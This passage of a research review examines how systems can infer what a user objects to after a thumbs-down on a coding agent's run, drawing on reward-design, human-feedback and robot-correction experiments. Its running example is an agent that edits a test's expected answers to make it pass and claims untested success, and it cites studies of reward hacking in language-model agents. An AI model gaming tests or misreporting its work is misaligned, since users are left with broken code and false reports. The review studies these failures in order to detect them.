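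Mindermann and colleagues point out that their method still can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in training, such as lava. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) therefore has the system propose new environments where the designer's answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution designed rewards for a simulated car. The system's proposals led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than random environments or ones that a simple formula rated as difficult. Some of its most useful proposals were near misses, which the list of violations didn't cover.

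### Where the inference can fail

All these methods need a list of features, or at least a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method would probably fail if the robot's only terrain features were red, green and blue values, because no weighted sum of those would match what Alice wants. He and Dragan respond to this problem by adding the missing feature and recalculating the posterior from all the earlier proxies. To do the same for an agent's user, the system would first have to detect that no listed feature explains the feedback, then return to the old trajectories, which it must have kept.

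The methods also depend on an accurate model of how people err. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming the standard exponential model damaged the inference far more than people's irrationality did. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) prove that in contrived cases a tiny error in the model can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. They also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model.

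For a thumbs-down, a bigger danger may be misjudging what the user was comparing the run with. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes they saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging. In simulated grids, the robot's average regret was highest, at 2.06, when the best option existed only in its assumptions and the person also had options it left out. Average regret was 0.23 when the robot's list included everything the person could choose and more. In the extreme cases, the robot learned the opposite of the person's true preferences.

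The same thing could happen with a rating. Suppose the user expected the agent to spend an hour on a careful repair, but the system assumes they expected ten minutes. If the agent took 25 minutes and got a thumbs-down, the system would interpret the rating as a complaint about slowness, and the agent would hurry next time. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger set of options when in doubt, and checking it with the person. For a rating, that would mean averaging over several runs the user might have expected.

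Calculating the posterior can take a lot of computation, because Z(w) sums over every proxy the designer might have written, and the system has to work out the behaviour each would produce. Mindermann and colleagues reduce the computation by offering only a few options at a time and reusing stored trajectories. For a thumbs-down, the sum has only two or three terms, one per button plus silence. It is harder to guess the run the user expected, which they never describe.

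Risk-averse planning can also make an agent timid. In the lava example, the robot would avoid the two unfamiliar squares even if they held gold, because the arithmetic would be the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the posterior to be better used for asking follow-up questions. How timid the agent becomes also depends on the baseline it compares its plans with. If the baseline is staying where it started, the agent would tend to stay put whenever the rewards are very uncertain. A coding agent would then leave the project untouched and the date-parsing test still failing. In Lavaland, typical behaviour from training worked best as the baseline, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was partly because the training and test maps were so similar.

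### Uses with language-model agents

Language-model agents still run into the problem that inverse reward design was meant to solve. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested several models in small grid worlds whose visible reward left out part of the real goal. In a world with a penalized shortcut, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points on the visible reward but 13.4 on the hidden reward. Training smaller models on the visible reward widened the gap, and assigning credit more finely to individual steps didn't fix it.

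Even so, researchers seem to have very rarely used inverse reward design itself with such agents in 2025 and 2026. More often, they have adopted its caution. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. The developers subtract this estimate from the reward during training and report that doing so limits reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar penalty when choosing the best of several answers to maths and reasoning problems. Both penalties are adjustable, so the system can be less cautious than one that always plans for the worst case.

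Other researchers still try to infer what the person wants. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to goals written in ordinary language, and can add or drop goals as the conversation goes on. This avoids a fixed feature list, but the method learns from what people say, and a bare thumbs-down contains no words. *AssistanceZero* (2025) tests an assistant that helps people build structures in Minecraft. For future work, it proposes a coding assistant that starts with uncertainty about the user's goal, represented as a set of tests the code should pass, and so has a reason to ask questions.

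## Experiments on what people mean when they disapprove

Every model in the previous sections assumes something about why people give bad ratings. Jeon and colleagues, for instance, treat a punishment as a sign that the person preferred the run they had expected. Researchers have tested assumptions like this by having people reward and punish a learner, usually a cartoon dog on a small grid. The people in these experiments know they are teaching and judge one move at a time. A user who presses thumbs-down after 40 steps rates all of them at once and may not think of it as teaching.

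### Punishment as a message

A learner could treat punishment as a loss to minimize or as a message that the last move was wrong. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses a task in which these two ideas lead to different feedback. A dog starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid. A path runs up the left side and along the top to a house in the top-right corner, and the other four squares are garden. The teacher wants the dog to follow the path into the house.

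Suppose the teacher gives +1 for each right move and −1 for each wrong one. The dog can go up twice and right once, come down through the garden in two moves, and step left to the start. Four of these six moves count as right, including the one that leaves the garden, so each lap earns 2 points. Going into the house earns one last point and ends the day, so a dog that is trying to collect points keeps circling instead of learning the path, as it would if it took the feedback as a message. A teacher who thought of rewards as incentives would prevent the circling, perhaps by rewarding only the arrival at the house.

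Thirty-nine people rated 24 moves, each made by a different dog, on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). For 36 of them, the ratings for at least one loop of moves added up to more than zero, and the six-move lap earned 1.20 points on average. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on this experiment, reported only one person whose feedback looked like points for a learner to accumulate.

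People also left the loophole open when a dog exploited it. In a later experiment, 180 people each trained one of six learning programs. The programs that treated feedback as evidence about the right move learned the whole task. The programs that maximized feedback learned to stay on the path but usually didn't go into the house, and their teachers didn't cut the rewards for moves along the way. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) attributes the same kind of circling to people tending to give more reward than punishment.

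If a thumbs-down is also a message, a developer shouldn't simply subtract it from the thumbs-ups. Suppose an agent gets a test to pass by rewriting its expected answers. Most users see "all tests pass" and press thumbs-up, while a few open the test and press thumbs-down. An agent that maximizes ratings would learn to keep making such edits, but one that treats the few thumbs-downs as information could learn that the edit was wrong and that the other users hadn't seen it. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that feedback from people generally works best when the learner treats it as information. They give the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences and who keeps writing them after the mentor stops reading.

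But even a message can be ambiguous. In the first experiment, 15 people judged whether each move was correct. Another 16 seemed to judge where the dog ended up, since they rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction. Similarly, one user of a coding agent might object to the agent changing a test, while another might object to being left with a test that no longer checks anything.

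### What silence means

Most runs get no rating, so it matters what a user means by not giving one. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) had people teach a cartoon dog to chase rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog ran towards one of the four edges. The trainer could reward the move, punish it or do nothing. The researchers sorted 227 training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct moves, and whether they responded to more than half of the incorrect ones.

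| Strategy | After a correct move | After an incorrect move | What silence suggests | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually a reward | Usually a punishment | Little | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Usually a reward | Usually nothing | A mistake | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually nothing | Usually a punishment | A correct move | 6 |
| Inactive | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Little | 3 |

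The mix of training strategies depends on who does the training. Loftin and colleagues had recruited many of these volunteers from dog-training groups, where people often train with treats alone. When paid online workers trained the same dog, 151 of 178 sessions were balanced and 25 were reward-focused. Neither group is strong evidence about software users, who might well give a rating only when something annoys them.

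Loftin and colleagues describe a strategy with two numbers. μ⁺ is the chance that the trainer stays silent after a move they consider correct, and μ⁻ is the same chance for a move they consider incorrect. With ε as the chance that the trainer misjudges the move,

P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

A reward-focused trainer with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 has an 18% chance of staying silent after a correct move and an 82% chance after an incorrect one. For a punishment-focused trainer with the two μ values swapped, the percentages are swapped too. Under either strategy, an explicit punishment is nine times as likely after an incorrect move as after a correct one, because that ratio depends only on ε.

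The learner usually doesn't know the trainer's strategy, so a second algorithm, I-SABL, infers it. Explicit rewards and punishments soon show the right move for some of the rat's positions. I-SABL estimates μ⁺ and μ⁻ from how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong moves at those positions. It then reinterprets the silences at the other positions, updates its guesses about the right moves, and repeats the process until the guesses stop changing.

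A simpler version, SABL, assumed a balanced trainer and so ignored silence. It learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that averaged the feedback as numbers. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues' *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014) also reports a second study, in which most people had trained dogs. I-SABL succeeded in 50% of those sessions and SABL in 23%.

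About 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit feedback was wrong, and one volunteer described hitting the wrong buttons. This is some reason to keep mis-clicks among the possible explanations for a negative rating, although someone who responds every two seconds probably mis-clicks more often than someone who rates a run once.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to watch videos of Pac-Man and mark moves as correct or bad. The volunteers stayed silent about 30% of the time. A learning program did best when it counted silence as approval, even when the researchers had told the volunteers that silence would count as criticism. This doesn't show that the volunteers meant to approve, because the moves in the videos were better than random ones, and a program that treated every move as good also beat one that treated every move as bad. Counting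 silence as approval would also work better for a competent coding agent, whatever the user's silence meant, because most of the agent's steps are sound.

We can infer very little from one unrated run if the user rarely rates anything. In the earlier calculation, the missing rating after a second run with reformatted files lowered R from 24% to 14%. If every chance of a click were a tenth as large, it would lower R only to 23%.

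### Praise early, blame later

People also change their feedback as the learner changes. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues told online workers that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at walking to a goal without crossing green squares. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50.

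The first step of the third round averaged +9.8 from people who had watched a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had watched an alright dog and −10.8 from those who had watched a good one. So people mildly praised the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and disapproved of the same step otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

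Q(s, a) is how well things are expected to turn out if the learner takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is how well they are expected to turn out if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse the action is than what this learner normally does.

Suppose a real repair is worth 10 points to a user, a test edit that the agent discloses is worth 2, and a hidden test edit is worth −5. If the agent normally hides its test edits, a disclosed edit has an advantage of 2 − (−5) = 7 and deserves praise. If the agent normally makes real repairs, the same disclosed edit has an advantage of 2 − 10 = −8.

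On this account, a thumbs-down from a regular user means "worse than usual", so something the agent does in every run can't explain it. If the agent has reformatted files every week without complaint, R becomes less likely. But the experiment only partly fits the formula, which gives a dog that repeats its usual behaviour an advantage of zero. People who had already watched the alright dog do the same thing twice gave it −18.3. They seem to have compared its behaviour partly with the route they wanted, or to have expected some progress by then. So a user could still give the fourth run a thumbs-down for a fault they put up with in the first three.

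MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH on this idea. It makes an action more or less likely in proportion to the feedback. A small wheeled robot using COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. One of the researchers trained the robot, so this is better evidence about the algorithm than about how ordinary people give feedback.

### Why reaction times don't help with a finished run

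When someone gives feedback live, its timing helps to identify the step. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, use this in a method called TAMER. It starts from a distribution of human reaction times. If f(x) is the probability density of reacting x seconds after an event, a step that began t₂ seconds before the button press and ended t₁ seconds before it gets a share of the credit equal to

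∫ f(x) dx, from t₁ to t₂

This is the probability that the person was reacting to that step. In one of their tasks a simulated car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. Knox and Stone assumed reaction times spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a new step is just beginning when the trainer presses the button, the shares are:

| Step began before the press | Step ended before the press | Share of the credit |
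|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 0 s | 0% |
| 0.30 s | 0.15 s | 25% |
| 0.45 s | 0.30 s | 37.5% |
| 0.60 s | 0.45 s | 37.5% |

The method worked well with attentive trainers. Nine people taught agents to play Tetris, with pieces falling slowly enough to judge one at a time, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The best comparable method needed 120 games to reach 50 lines, although other programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

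The date-parsing run averaged one step every 37.5 seconds. If the user clicks half a second after the final message, TAMER gives that message all the credit. If they spend a minute reading first, no step falls inside the window. The developer could stretch the window over the whole run, but spreading the blame evenly would give each step only 2.5%. Knox and Stone left open what to do when behaviour is hidden or its results come late, and a long agent run has both problems.

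COACH partly avoids this problem by letting the trainer choose how far back a signal applies, which a thumbs-down button doesn't allow. On the robot, the effect of an ordinary reward or punishment halved with roughly every half-second into the past, while the effect of a special large reward took nearly four minutes to halve.

### Judging the whole from its worst and last moments

A rating given at the end of a task depends on memory. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) studied judgments from memory using cold water. In the short trial, people held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still painful but less so. A significant majority chose to repeat the long trial rather than the short one.

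This result is hard to explain if people judge an experience by adding up its pain. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) point out that, logically, extra moments of misery should make an experience worse. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 for the 60 seconds at 14 °C and averages 6 during the long trial's warmer half-minute, ending at 5. Adding up the pain second by second gives 480 for the short trial and 660 for the long one. But if people average the worst moment and the last one, the short trial scores 8 and the long one 6.5, so the long one seems better. Psychologists call this the peak-end rule. The abstract of *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* claims only that the worst and final moments often dominate such judgments and that duration plays a small part.

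The earlier sections use weighted sums, which add up the contributions of individual steps. If the peak-end rule holds for ratings of agents, the rating of a whole session can differ from the sum of the ratings its steps would have received individually. Thirty-nine acceptable steps wouldn't make up for one awful step, and a second, milder fault might not lower the rating any further. People also tend to remember bad experiences better than good ones, so a thumbs-down may depend more on the worst moment than on the last.

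For the date-parsing run, this favours the final message and whichever of E or R the user found worse. It counts against S, because S is a complaint about duration. But the moments that matter are the ones the user experienced. A user who was away during step 12 had no bad moment then. Their worst moment may come when they open the test, ten minutes after the run ended. The final message was false, but a user who believes it experiences a good ending, which could even improve the rating.

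The cold-water result may not fully apply to long agent tasks. Participants felt every second and had no lasting effects once they took their hand out, whereas a user skips most of a run and then has to work with the resulting code. Waiting also holds up a user who has other work to do, so duration may matter more than it did in the experiment.

### What the user saw before clicking

An early step that the user never saw can only have prompted the thumbs-down through its effects. The next table repeats the calculation from the theory section for three users who looked at different things. For E or C, the chance of a thumbs-down is now 0.05 if the user had no way of noticing it and 0.9 if they discovered it. The priors and the other chances are unchanged. These numbers are again invented.

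| Candidate | Read the final message and the list of changed files | Also opened the test | Also ran all the tests, and an unrelated one failed, but didn't open the edited test |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: edited the test | 6% | 54% | 4% |
| D: added a dependency | 29% | 14% | 18% |
| R: reformatted 30 files | 48% | 24% | 30% |
| S: was slow | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| C: claimed untested success | 4% | 2% | 40% |
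| N: nothing the agent did | 4% | 2% | 2% |

The run and the click are the same in all three columns, but the most likely objection differs. A product that recorded which files the user opened could distinguish these cases. It could also apply TAMER's idea to the user's reading instead of the agent's steps. A thumbs-down two seconds after the user opens the changed test is much stronger evidence for E than one given before the user has opened any file.

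## Experiments with corrections and with asking for the reason

After a thumbs-down, the system has to guess what the user would have preferred. A correction shows part of that preference. If the user restores the expected answer in the date-parsing test by hand, the difference between their version and the agent's points to E. Robotics researchers have studied corrections that people make by pushing a robot's arm while it moves, and later studies have asked people for their reasons.

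### Learning from a push

Robot arms traditionally handled a push as a disturbance. The arm gave way and then returned to its planned path, so the person had to keep pushing. Starting in 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues instead treated the push as evidence about the reward function. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) describes the full method.

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee to a table. It plans its path with a weighted sum of features, such as the length of the path, the closeness of the cup to the table and the tilt of the cup. Someone thinks the cup is too high and pushes the arm down. The push happens at one moment, so the robot first works out a whole path the person might have preferred. It bends the planned path at the point of the push, moves the neighbouring points along with it, and leaves the two ends where they were. It then updates its weights:

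w_new = w_old + α · [φ(ξ_h) − φ(ξ_r)]

Here ξ_r is the robot's planned path, ξ_h is the bent path, φ lists the amount of each feature in a path, and α sets the size of the update. A feature's weight goes up if the bent path has more of that feature than the planned one, and down if it has less. The robot then replans the rest of the movement with the new weights.

The weights aren't tied to one place, so a robot that someone has pushed closer to one table will also move closer to the next. This saves the person a second push if they generally want cups carried low, but the robot has over-generalized if they only wanted the cup to pass under a lamp.

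The difference in brackets resembles the one Jeon and colleagues use for punishment, which is between the expected run and the actual one. Unlike punishment, a push provides a rough version of the expected run.

Losey and colleagues tested the method with ten people, who taught a robot arm to keep a cup upright, carry it lower or keep it away from a laptop. People pushed the learning robot less hard and for less time than a robot that treated pushes as disturbances, and the learning robot did the tasks better. On a seven-point scale, people rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, but they didn't find it more predictable. The researchers chose the goals and showed them to the participants beforehand, so the study doesn't test how well people correct a robot when they are still deciding what they want.

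### One push, several changed features

It is hard to push an arm with seven joints so that only one feature of its motion changes. Someone who pushes the cup towards the table may also tilt it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the push raises closeness to the table by 0.3 and tilt by 0.1. With α = 1, the update adds 0.3 to the weight of closeness and 0.1 to the weight of tilt. The robot has learned to favour tilting a cup of coffee, and the person has to push again to undo this.

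Losey and colleagues therefore tried a rule that assumes each push is about a single feature. If the person meant to change feature i, the probability of the observed change is

P(Δφ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i · Δφ|)

where Δφ is the change in the features, and J_i is the change that would follow from adjusting only the weight of feature i. J_i takes too long to calculate while the arm is moving, so the robot assumes that adjusting one weight changes mainly the matching feature. The likeliest intended feature is then simply the one that changed most. In the example, the robot updates closeness to the table and ignores the tilt.

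In simulations where the simulated person tended to accidentally pull the cup towards their own body, this rule reduced the average number of corrected time steps from 5.24 to 3.56. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, both rules gave the same result.

A study with twelve people gave more mixed results. In one task, where the cup was both too high and at the wrong angle, the one-feature rule learned weights closer to the right ones than the rule that updated everything, although it could learn about only one of the two faults from each push. In the other task, where only the height was wrong, the one-feature rule disturbed the cup's angle less but learned the height significantly less well. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people felt they had less to undo, but it didn't significantly reduce how long or how hard they pushed.

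So the one-feature rule did worse at teaching the height, even though its assumption was true in that task. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule may help more when the teaching is complex, but they don't settle the question. The rule can fail if, for example, a push changes the tilt by 0.4 and the height by 0.3, because the robot then updates only the tilt and learns nothing about the height. The rule also loses information whenever a person means to change two things with one push.

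Programmers can make the same kind of broad correction. A user who discards all the agent's changes and starts again has reversed E, D and R, even if only E bothered them. The rule would pick the largest change, which is R if the system counts files. Losey and colleagues scaled their features so that the robot was equally sensitive to each, but a coding agent has no obvious scale for comparing 30 reformatted files with one falsified test.

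### Reading corrections together

People often need several corrections to get what they want, and the first may make something else worse. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) had two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong part of a table. Participants had to steer the bag to the right place without squeezing or stretching it, but could push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the goal deformed the bag a little, and pushing the second restored its shape. A robot that interprets the first push without considering the second concludes that the person doesn't mind deforming the bag.

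Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of K corrections under each candidate set of weights:

D = Σ α^(K−t) · R(ξ_t) − γ · Σ ‖a_t‖²

R(ξ_t) is the reward of the path after correction t, and a_t is the push. α makes earlier corrections count for less, and γ sets the penalty on effort. The robot compares D with the highest value anyone could have reached with K corrections under the same weights. A candidate becomes more likely if the person's pushes come close to that best possible sequence. So deforming the bag slightly is consistent with caring about its shape, because nobody could have redirected it without doing so.

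Nine people each did the task five times, and the robot had to choose between three possible reward functions.

| How the robot read the corrections | Correct reward function inferred |
|---|---|
| As a sequence | 82% |
| Each one independently | 31% |
| Only the final path | 53% |

Reading each push independently was no better than guessing, which would have been right 33% of the time. The final path alone did better than chance but still missed a lot, because no path that people could produce showed both preferences throughout. In a simulated navigation task with 15 people, the final path was about as informative as the sequence of corrections when there was one robot to correct, but much less informative when there were two.

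Suppose the user of the coding agent removes the new package, which breaks the date code, and then writes a replacement. Together, the two edits suggest that the user wants working code without the package, whereas the first edit alone suggests that they would rather have broken code than a new package. A system given only the finished code can also infer what the user wants, but not which problem they fixed first.

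### When no known feature explains the correction

All these methods choose among features the robot already has. If someone pushes the arm to keep coffee away from their clothes, and the robot has no feature for distance from people, it will adjust something else. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot estimates how well any of its known features can explain what the person did, an estimate called situational confidence.

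Bobu and colleagues infer β, the measure of how reliably people choose what they prefer, from the person's behaviour instead of fixing it in advance. If the person seems to act at random even under the best set of weights, β is low and the robot has probably missed what they care about.

For pushes, the robot compares the actual push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

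β̂ = k / [2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)]

Here u is the actual push, u\* is the gentlest equivalent, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is the penalty on effort. With k = 7, λ = 0.5 and a push whose squared size is 10, β̂ is 7 if the gentlest equivalent has a squared size of 9, and 1 if it has a squared size of 3. Someone who wants the cup lower will push roughly straight down, so a person who pushes mostly sideways probably wanted something else.

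The robot estimates the probability that a known feature explains the push by comparing β̂ with its typical values in earlier trials where the robot had the relevant feature and in trials where it didn't. It then multiplies the ordinary update by that probability, so it learns as before when the probability is near 1 and leaves its weights almost unchanged when it is near 0.

Twelve people corrected a robot arm on four tasks, and in two of them the robot lacked the relevant feature. In those two, the movements of a robot that estimated its confidence ended up significantly closer to the correct ones than those of a robot that learned from every push. In the other two, the difference was not significant. People also noticed less unintended learning in the robot that estimated its confidence, but they didn't rate it as better at understanding or completing the task. This makes sense, because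 the method stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it the right one.

The method can also assign high confidence to a wrong inference. In another experiment, people guided the arm by hand to keep a cup away from their bodies, and some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for the person, so it inferred from those paths, with high confidence, that people were protecting the laptop.

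Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that low confidence is ambiguous too. The robot can't tell whether it lacks a feature or has a wrong model of how people act, and it may mistake a missing feature for slight clumsiness. In their data, confidence fell even when the robot had the relevant feature. When people tried to avoid the laptop, which the robot knew about, one good path put the most likely β at 100, but adding the other eleven paths, two of which came too close to the laptop, lowered it to about 1. A robot with more features is also more likely to have one that fits any single correction by accident, so it needs many varied corrections to detect that something is missing.

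This method can't use a bare thumbs-down, because a click takes the same effort whatever the reason for it and doesn't show what the user wanted changed. An edit gives the system that information. Suppose the agent had also deleted a comment explaining why the parser accepts two-digit years, and the user put back only that comment. The edit would leave the test, the package and the 30 files as they were, so the system could infer that its list of objections was incomplete.

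### Corrections in words

Since 2024, several researchers have used language models to get around the fixed list of features. In *Don't Yell at Your Robot*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2024) present only a proof of concept, which turns a push into a written description and adds it to the instructions of the language model that controls the robot. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model uses spoken or written corrections to add a missing feature, broaden one that is too specific or remove one that doesn't matter. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. For the coding agent, broadening a feature could mean replacing "edits the date-parsing test" with "edits any expected answer to suit faulty code".

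*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a way to detect gaps before anything goes wrong. People's demonstrations vary little in a feature they care about and manage to show, so wide variation suggests they may have neglected that feature. The robot tells people which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations of those. These requests recovered the intended reward significantly better than random ones.

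Other systems apply language models to ordinary chat and product feedback. *FaST* (2025) has a model propose features that distinguish possible answers, so nobody has to list them by hand, and then score each answer from 1 to 5 on every feature. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) has a model extract preferences about type, year and genre from a single message to a film recommender, and return nothing if the message reveals none. Its instructions have to specify that "the recommendations are not comedies" means the user wants comedies. Without that rule, a system could easily read those words as a description or even as praise.

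In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model first decides whether a user's reaction clearly judges the result. Sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort don't count. A second call then scores only the attempts that received a clear verdict, as 100, 80, 20 or 0. This would help with N, because the system could decline to learn from an unclear reaction. But a score of 20 means that one part of the attempt missed what the user asked for, without showing which part.

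### Showing people a changed run

If the user has typed nothing, the system can ask what went wrong, but people often can't answer such an open question, especially when the cause lies inside the robot. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, give the example of a home robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs but crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner could blame the coffee table, the mug's position or its material.

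In a pilot study, Peng and colleagues asked five people to name, without help, the features that mattered in a robot's task. None did better than chance. Two listed too many features because they weren't sure how each would affect the robot. The other three listed too few because they had trouble imagining other situations. When the robot had to put an object on a blue pan, they named the target's colour but not its shape, because they assumed the target would be a pan.

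The method therefore shows people a counterfactual, meaning a version of events in which one thing is different. It has four steps:

1. The user watches the failed run and demonstrates what the robot should have done.
2. The system searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act like the demonstration. In the example, it replaces the glass mug with a ceramic one.
3. The user watches the successful run in the changed scene and says whether that difference should matter for the task.
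4. If it shouldn't, the system copies the demonstration with many versions of the irrelevant feature, such as mugs of other materials, and trains the robot on all of them.

Twenty people each judged 12 simulated tasks. They were significantly better at identifying what had changed since the robot's training when they saw the counterfactual than when they saw only the failure. The gain was largest in a tabletop task with 29 possible shapes and 81 possible colours. When the changed feature mattered to the goal, for example because the goal was specifically a blue object, people correctly rejected the alternative 79% of the time.

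These results measure two kinds of knowledge. People have to understand the robot to identify why it failed, but they can reject a red object when they asked for a blue one just by knowing what they want. A thumbs-down depends more on knowing what they want. But the researchers had assigned the goals, so the 79% shows how well people apply a preference they were given. It may not carry over to an annoyed user who has to work out their own preference.

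For the date-parsing run, a system could ask, "If the agent had done everything else the same but hadn't reformatted the 30 files, would you still object?" In the invented posterior from the theory section, R had a probability of 24% after the thumbs-down. A user whose objection was R would say no, and so would someone who had clicked by accident. Everyone else would say yes. If answers are always truthful, a no raises R's probability to 93%, a yes rules it out as the chief objection, and the answer gives about 0.83 bits on average. If people answer correctly only 79% of the time, a no raises R's probability to 53%, a yes lowers it to 8%, and the average falls to 0.20 bits, which is still more than the 0.12 bits from the rating.

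A user who answers yes may still object to the reformatting, since R and E may each bother them enough to press thumbs-down. The system can also ask about a good run with one fault added: "If the agent had repaired the parser properly but also reformatted the 30 files, would you object?" If E and R are the only faults in question, the two answers separate four kinds of user.

| What earns a thumbs-down | Same run without the reformatting | Proper repair with the reformatting |
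|---|---|---|
| Only the edited test | Objects | Accepts |
| Only the reformatting | Accepts | Objects |
| Either one | Objects | Objects |
| Only both together | Accepts | Accepts |

The run is easy to describe without step 27 because nothing later depends on the formatting. Step 12 is harder to remove. If the agent leaves the test alone and changes nothing else, the test still fails. The question then has to include what the agent does instead, such as repairing the parser or admitting that it couldn't, and the user may accept one but not the other. Peng and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their scenes. Their system needed an editor that could change any listed feature, and it tried the possible changes one by one, which they say may not be practical outside simulations.

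### Treating what goes unmentioned as irrelevant

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which features drove a choice and also learn from the features people don't mention. Their main example is a forager who says they prefer one mushroom to another because of its colour and shape. The forager doesn't mention weight, so the system infers that weight made no difference. It can then swap the weights of the two mushrooms and assume the preference stays the same.

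If the mushrooms differ in six features and the person mentions only one, the system can swap any combination of the other five, which turns one comparison into 2⁵ = 32, including the original. Peng and colleagues combine these comparisons with questions about single features, such as which mushroom has the better smell.

In simulations, the combined method needed fewer examples than ordinary comparisons to learn accurate reward functions, and it helped most when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better than comparisons alone on a flight-booking task with eight features, where GPT-4 converted people's descriptions of their preferences into lists of relevant features.

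The researchers then recruited 36 people, 12 for each kind of question, to answer 30 questions each about mushrooms. The answers again favoured the combined method. People who compared every feature but didn't write descriptions took significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, and found it harder to express their preferences. People who also wrote descriptions showed neither effect, which is odd because they had more to do. With only 12 people in each group, this may be due to chance differences between the groups, so the study is weak evidence that giving reasons adds no time or difficulty.

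The inference is riskier after a thumbs-down. Suppose the user explains the rating with "you changed the test". They may have named only the worst fault. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they also mind the reformatting, and a 60% chance that they would mention it if they did. Their silence then lowers the probability that they mind it to 29%. If they never opened the list of changed files, the chance that they would mention it is perhaps 5%, and their silence lowers the probability only to 49%. C is an even clearer case, because a user who believes that all the tests passed can't complain that the agent didn't run them.

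A feature that the person doesn't mention could be irrelevant in general, or only for the values in that comparison. Peng and colleagues made the second, more cautious assumption and swapped only the values that the person had seen. For the coding agent, that would mean treating the reformatting as acceptable in runs much like this one, and leaving open whether the user would accept it across 300 files.

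### What a question costs

Users of real products rarely volunteer reasons. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 3.89% contain any feedback, some of it as vague as "wrong". They interviewed 16 regular users and grouped the obstacles to giving feedback under common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. They then built an interface with six aids for giving feedback and compared it with ChatGPT. The 20 people who tried both gave better feedback, and gave it more often, with the aids. However, these people had agreed to take part in a study, and a user who has pressed thumbs-down and closed the window may not answer any questions.

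The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes SAGE-Agent, which asks for clarification only when the expected value of the answer outweighs the trouble of asking. In the date-parsing example, a truthful answer to "Was it the edited test?" raises the chance that the system's best guess is right from 36% to 61%, because the system can switch its guess to R if the user says no. The question is worth asking if acting on a wrong guess is more than about four times as bad as the interruption. If users answer correctly only 79% of the time, a wrong guess has to be nearly nine times as bad.

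## Experiments on learning the wrong cause

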